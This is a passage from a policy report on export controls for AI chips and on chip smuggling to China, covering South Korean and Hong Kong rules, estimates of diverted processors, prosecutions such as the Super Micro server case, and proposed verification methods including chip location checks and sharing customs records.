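South Korea's rules also give exporters duties that bear directly on diversion. An exporter must verify the purchaser, the consignee and the end user before applying for a licence, and must stop shipping if the deal may no longer match the licence. If a foreign customer asks for consent to resell the goods, the exporter must consult the licensing authority first. A change of end user requires a new licence. These rules would make it harder for a buyer to resell goods bought under a licence, though a buyer who means to deceive the seller will not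 ask for consent.

South Korea's catch-all control is aimed mainly at weapons of mass destruction. The country also has long lists of otherwise uncontrolled goods that it restricts for particular countries. The list for Russia grew from 57 items in 2022 to 1,402, according to Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026). The revised form for these goods names Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus, but not China.

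Korean customs reported 770.3 billion won of trade security violations from January to May 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Illicit exports of strategic items made up 243 billion won of this. Neither figure shows how much, if any, involved AI chips.

At an event in July 2026, a senior South Korean trade ministry official said that policy had focused on items agreed in the international regimes and would now include "strategic" export controls to make Korean industry more competitive (Asia Today's *산업부, ‘무역안보’ 넘어 ‘산업안보’ 시대 선언…수출통제 기업지원 확대* (2026)). This is an unusually open statement of a commercial motive from the country chairing the Wassenaar Plenary.

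### Hong Kong

Hong Kong has its own customs territory and export control law, separate from mainland China's, so a server sent from Hong Kong to Shenzhen is an export. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *戰略貿易管制通告第 3/2026號* (2026) cites the Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations as the legal basis. Under these regulations, officials license both imports and exports and certify that goods have arrived. Hong Kong should therefore have the import records for listed goods that Malaysia lacks.

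Hong Kong's control list follows those of the multilateral regimes and sets the same 70 WT limit for computers as Singapore's. An H100 server needs a licence, but a B300 server does not unless another entry applies. Hong Kong also controls the transhipment of listed goods, though goods that stay on the same ship or aircraft need a licence only if they are on a shorter list. Its catch-all control covers weapons of mass destruction but not conventional military use.

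On paper, Hong Kong is about as strict as Singapore. They differ more in how they treat American controls. Hong Kong's government carries out UN sanctions but refuses to enforce unilateral ones. Its trade department does circulate mainland China's catalogue of dual-use goods that need licences, whose latest version took effect on 1 January 2026 (China's Ministry of Commerce's *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025)).

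The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for chip exports, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that the November rule does the same for remote access. A B300 server going to Hong Kong therefore needs an American licence, even though Hong Kong's own control list doesn't include it.

Smugglers can still use Hong Kong if they lie about the destination earlier in the journey. Eight of the servers in the Keelung case allegedly passed through Hong Kong. In October 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted 10 people on charges of reselling military-grade chips from two American companies to Hong Kong for delivery to China, according to Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026).

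### Whether membership predicts strictness

Suppose a trader wants to sell B300 servers to a civilian company in China that is not on any blacklist. Of the five economies in the table, only South Korea clearly requires a permit because of the chips' performance. It is also the only Wassenaar member of the five, which might suggest that membership makes a state stricter.

Membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement probably helped South Korea act early. Its officials took part in the talks in Vienna, so they knew what other members were willing to control before the EU published its list. But Wassenaar did not oblige South Korea to list AI processors, and another member, Russia, blocked the proposed entry.

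Governments that belong to the same export control regimes do not always trust one another. In 2019 South Korea removed Japan from its group of most trusted destinations, although both belong to all four regimes. Korean exporters then needed five documents instead of three for an individual licence to Japan, and the time allowed for review rose from 5 days to 15, according to Shina Ilbo's *정부 ‘전략물자 수출입고시 개정안’ 시행…日 백색국가 제외*.

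Relations with the United States explain more of the differences among the non-members. Taiwan and Malaysia have made commitments on export controls in trade agreements with Washington, and both are adopting American definitions or have promised to. Taiwan restricted Huawei and SMIC by name before any Wassenaar member except the United States. Hong Kong has little to gain from copying American controls, since Washington would treat it as part of China anyway. Singapore wants American chips but also wants to treat Washington and Beijing alike, and its policy is a compromise between these aims.

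So far, however, governments under American pressure have been quicker to promise controls than to make them law. Taiwan has set no date for its new controls, and Malaysia's directive still applies only where a link to weapons of mass destruction is suspected. Five economies are also too few to prove a general rule.

American officials don't seem to judge countries by Wassenaar membership alone either. The five countries that need licences under the November rule are all outside Wassenaar, but Taiwan is also outside it and is not one of the five.

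## Judging whether the controls are enforced

Nobody outside the smuggling networks can count the AI chips that reach China illegally, so estimates rely on court cases, news investigations and trade records. The most detailed estimate is the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 processors by the end of 2025, but the true figure could plausibly be less than half or more than twice that. Prosecutions, inspections and budgets are easier to count, but they are less clear evidence of how well the controls are enforced.

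### Estimates of the chips diverted to China

Researchers usually convert different processors into "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

The figure of 660,000 comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results, giving more weight to the first method.

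The first method starts with chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain. Indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

Two cases, one against people linked to Super Micro and the other concerning Megaspeed, make up almost 90 per cent of the 282,000. The Megaspeed figure is the at least 136,000 processors the company imported minus the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at the company's sites. In its model, Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing processors went to China. The list also includes about 15,600 H100s attributed to Aperia and Li Ming, although the published Singaporean charges do not allege that any of their servers reached China.

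The result depends most on how much smuggling has escaped notice. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggled chips, with a middle value of 25 per cent. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 600,000 at 25 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI based its middle value partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those rates are a sensible starting point, but nobody has shown that chip smuggling is detected about as often.

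The second method multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The low figures give a total of fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ones give 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but the width of the range shows that reporting on sellers cannot narrow the estimate much by itself.

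Epoch AI took much of this method from earlier work by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

The table shows the main estimates as Epoch AI compiled them, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

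| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built its figure on the CNAS estimate for 2024, so an error in that estimate would carry over. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were new, fast models. None of the three estimates covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

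Researchers who count only documented shipments get far smaller totals. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips in a little over six months. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in the records. Its work is better evidence of who buys the chips and how they travel than of how many there are.

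### Trade statistics that do not match

An outsider can also compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. An importer in China has less reason to hide the goods than the exporter in Malaysia, because selling the chips is not illegal in China.

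The gap has innocent explanations too. Customs services often record imports by country of origin and exports by their next known destination. If a Malaysian company sells a server to a trader in Hong Kong who resells it in Shenzhen, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. The figures also cover servers without restricted chips. A gap of $3.2 billion is large enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't show that any particular shipment was illegal.

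A sudden rise in trade is even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from about $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025. Malaysia was building data centres quickly, but some of the servers may also have gone on to China. Investigators could test this by comparing the number of servers a country imports with the number its data centres have the power and space to run.

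### The American case over Super Micro servers

The largest American prosecution is the March 2026 case against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a company in South-east Asia, which prosecutors have not named, posed as the end user of servers that brokers then sent to China.

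The South-east Asian company spent roughly $2.5 billion on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025, and reports often give that figure as the value of the smuggled servers. The only amount that prosecutors specifically say went to China is at least $510 million, over a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also say that most of the company's orders were diverted, so Epoch AI's model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the diverted servers.

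The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the customer accounted for 5% of Super Micro's revenue from 2024 to 2025. A manufacturer would normally know a customer of that size well. Prosecutors say the defendants deceived Super Micro's compliance staff with false documents and thousands of non-working replica servers, which they set out for an audit in August 2025. Some of the replicas were later used to prepare for a US Department of Commerce inspection.

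Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and faces sentencing in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw and Chang did.

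The same prosecutors' office is also examining whether Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed, or entities linked to her helped smuggle Super Micro products, according to The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*. Prosecutors have not charged her.

### Why the number of prosecutions is a poor measure

American prosecutors have brought several other cases. Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to send chips to China through Thailand. Around the start of October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

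Such a list could mean that the United States enforces its rules well or that many people break them. A country where smugglers make 1,000 shipments a year and officials catch 1 per cent would report ten cases, and so would a country where smugglers make 20 and officials catch half. South Korea's customs service recorded more trade security violations in the first five months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and the increase is ambiguous for the same reason.

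A country with no prosecutions is just as hard to judge. Malaysia has announced no charges under its AI chip directive, but that may only be because the directive covers so few sales. Singapore's prosecutors charged fraud in the server cases, so those cases do not appear in any count of export control charges.

Individual cases can reveal more than totals. In Taiwan's Keelung case, customs officers stopped 56 of the 130 servers before they left, which shows that the authorities could interrupt a scheme in progress. Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip, so it shows that police acted on information but is little evidence of whether routine checks would have found the servers. Delay also matters, because Sun will be sentenced more than two years after the shipments of spring 2025, and Nvidia has released faster chips since those shipments.

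### Inspections, budgets and rankings

An end-use check shows whether particular goods were at a particular site on a particular day. The number of checks therefore means little unless readers also know how officials chose the sites and how often they found something wrong. If officials visit only suspicious buyers, a high failure rate does not mean that most buyers cheat. A site can also pass a visual inspection after the real servers have gone, as the replicas in the Super Micro case show.

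A refused inspection can also be informative. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of its shipments were blocked (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but he accepted that others had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China, and blamed "our customers' customers' customer".

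An agency's budget shows how much it could do to enforce the controls. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for the 2027 financial year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says that even this would not fully close the bureau's resource gap, and that its technology is outdated. The unnamed customer in the Super Micro case spent more than five times the requested budget on servers in two years, and BIS also has to oversee exports of many other goods. Its new licence requirements for Singapore and four other countries add to its work.

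BIS and Singapore Customs are hard to compare because Singapore Customs publishes examples of its enforcement without totals. Staff counts would also need careful interpretation, since a customs officer in Singapore may handle permits for chemicals and aircraft parts as well as servers.

The best-known ranking of national systems is the Peddling Peril Index, from the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington. It scores about 200 countries and territories on their international commitments, laws, trade monitoring, controls on proliferation financing and enforcement. The index is useful for finding countries with no export control law, but much less useful for AI chips, because it mainly covers weapons of mass destruction. A country can have a good law, trained officers and a long control list, and still let a trader export a B300 server without a permit.

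### Checking documents and hardware

Avellar and Grunewald looked for export verification methods that governments could introduce within about a year. They rated how effective each method would be and how much access to the buyer's premises it would need.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| Visiting the data centre | High | Invasive |
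| Inspecting by video | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Asking for randomly chosen chips to be sent in | High | Relatively invasive |
| Measuring a chip's response time | High | Not invasive |

To trace documents, an auditor takes a random sample of chips and compares the licence, invoice, shipping records and warehouse logs at every step. This would reveal a shipment that went to the wrong address, or one that left with 100 servers and arrived with 80. It would catch careless or moderately skilled smugglers, but it depends on records that a company can forge. Auditors would also have trouble getting records from a foreign reseller without its government's help. The paper therefore treats the method mainly as a check on American companies and their subsidiaries.

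An inventory check compares the serial numbers in a data centre with those on record. American record-keeping rules do not generally require inventory logs, so inspectors may not know which chips they should find. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending a requirement that already applies to some approved data centres. Inspectors should also test that the machines work, which would make replicas much less useful.

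Inspectors can usually detect large-scale diversion without examining every chip, but a small sample is likely to miss the theft of a few. Suppose a data centre should have 2,000 processors but 10 per cent are missing. If an inspector asks to see 20 at random, the chance of picking at least one missing processor is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If only 1 per cent are missing, the chance falls to about 18 per cent.

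The same arithmetic applies to the proposal for random returns, in which the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. Data centres already replace faulty processors, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year according to a study cited in the paper. BIS could lend the owner a replacement during the check, but it would need a register of chip owners, secure storage and trained embassy staff.

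Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Those governments may well object, because sending hardware to a foreign embassy at two days' notice goes further than the inspections Singapore has offered to help with. Independent auditors might be easier to accept and would reduce the burden on BIS, but the United States has no system for accrediting them yet.

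Video inspections would save auditors travel, but the companies would have to install secure cameras or walk an auditor through the building on a video call. The auditor would also have to be able to tell live video from AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald recommend making unpredictable requests during the call, and they treat video as a supplement to physical visits.

### Checking location from the chip itself

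Location verification would show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long it takes to reply with a cryptographic signature that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take 5 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

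A fast reply would not show whether the chip was in Singapore or just across the border in Malaysia, and a slow one could come from a distant chip or a congested network. The method also works only after someone has installed and connected the chip, so it would not detect diversion during shipping. If a chip never replied, officials would have to find out whether it was in a warehouse, broken or in China. Avellar and Grunewald accept that a capable operator could interfere with the measurements, and recommend a central register of chips and many trusted servers near high-risk countries.

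The paper estimates that the firmware (the chip's built-in software) would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These figures look modest, but they exclude the cost of investigating suspicious or missing replies. Engineers have already tested a simple version of the system on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

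The US Chip Security Act would require such checks, though not necessarily of this kind. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Department of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or within a foreign country, so it would apply to a resale between two companies in Singapore. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic site audits would satisfy this requirement. Rehman argues that audits should be random, since advance notice gives a dishonest company time to prepare, and that a year is too long to wait. The first criticism is fair, but the department could require random audits when it writes the detailed rules.

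The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but the company's development work supports Foster's account.

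The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a congressman who voted for strict satellite controls in 1998, argues that those controls led foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. It warns that buyers of AI chips could likewise turn to China, where Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in the first half of 2026. The satellite comparison fits slow licensing better than a cheap software update. Still, a foreign government might reasonably hesitate to fill a national data centre with chips that report to servers run by an American company.

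Lawmakers have cleared the bill and the MATCH Act for inclusion in the annual defence package, Eastland reports, but the bill had not become law by 5 December. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had discussed it and two related bills with Congress but had not endorsed them by mid-November.

A location check does not reveal who is using a chip. A processor in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company rented it all day. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to hide what they are doing. Chips that reliably measure their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop,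 and about four more years to become widespread.

### Sharing customs records

Customs services could find some diversion with information they already collect. If Singapore sent Malaysia its export declarations for AI servers, Malaysian officials could check that each shipment arrived and look for later exports of the same models. Sharing these records would help with cases like Aperia and Megaspeed, where Singapore's investigators had records only up to the point where the goods left the country. It could also explain part of the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures.

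Matching records works only if both sides describe the goods in enough detail. Singapore's request that traders declare the brand and model helps, but Malaysia would have to collect better information too. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had formed a task force. Twenty months later, his successor told parliament that the government did not know who was importing the chips.

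The equipment would probably cost little compared with a programme of inspections, since both countries already have electronic customs systems. The legal work would be harder, because Singapore's export control law restricts what officials may pass to foreign governments, and B300 servers are not on its control list. Companies would worry about competitors learning who their customers are, and both governments might object if the United States received all the data automatically. The two governments could begin by exchanging only models, quantities, serial numbers and dates, and ask for customers' names when the two sets of records for a shipment don't match.
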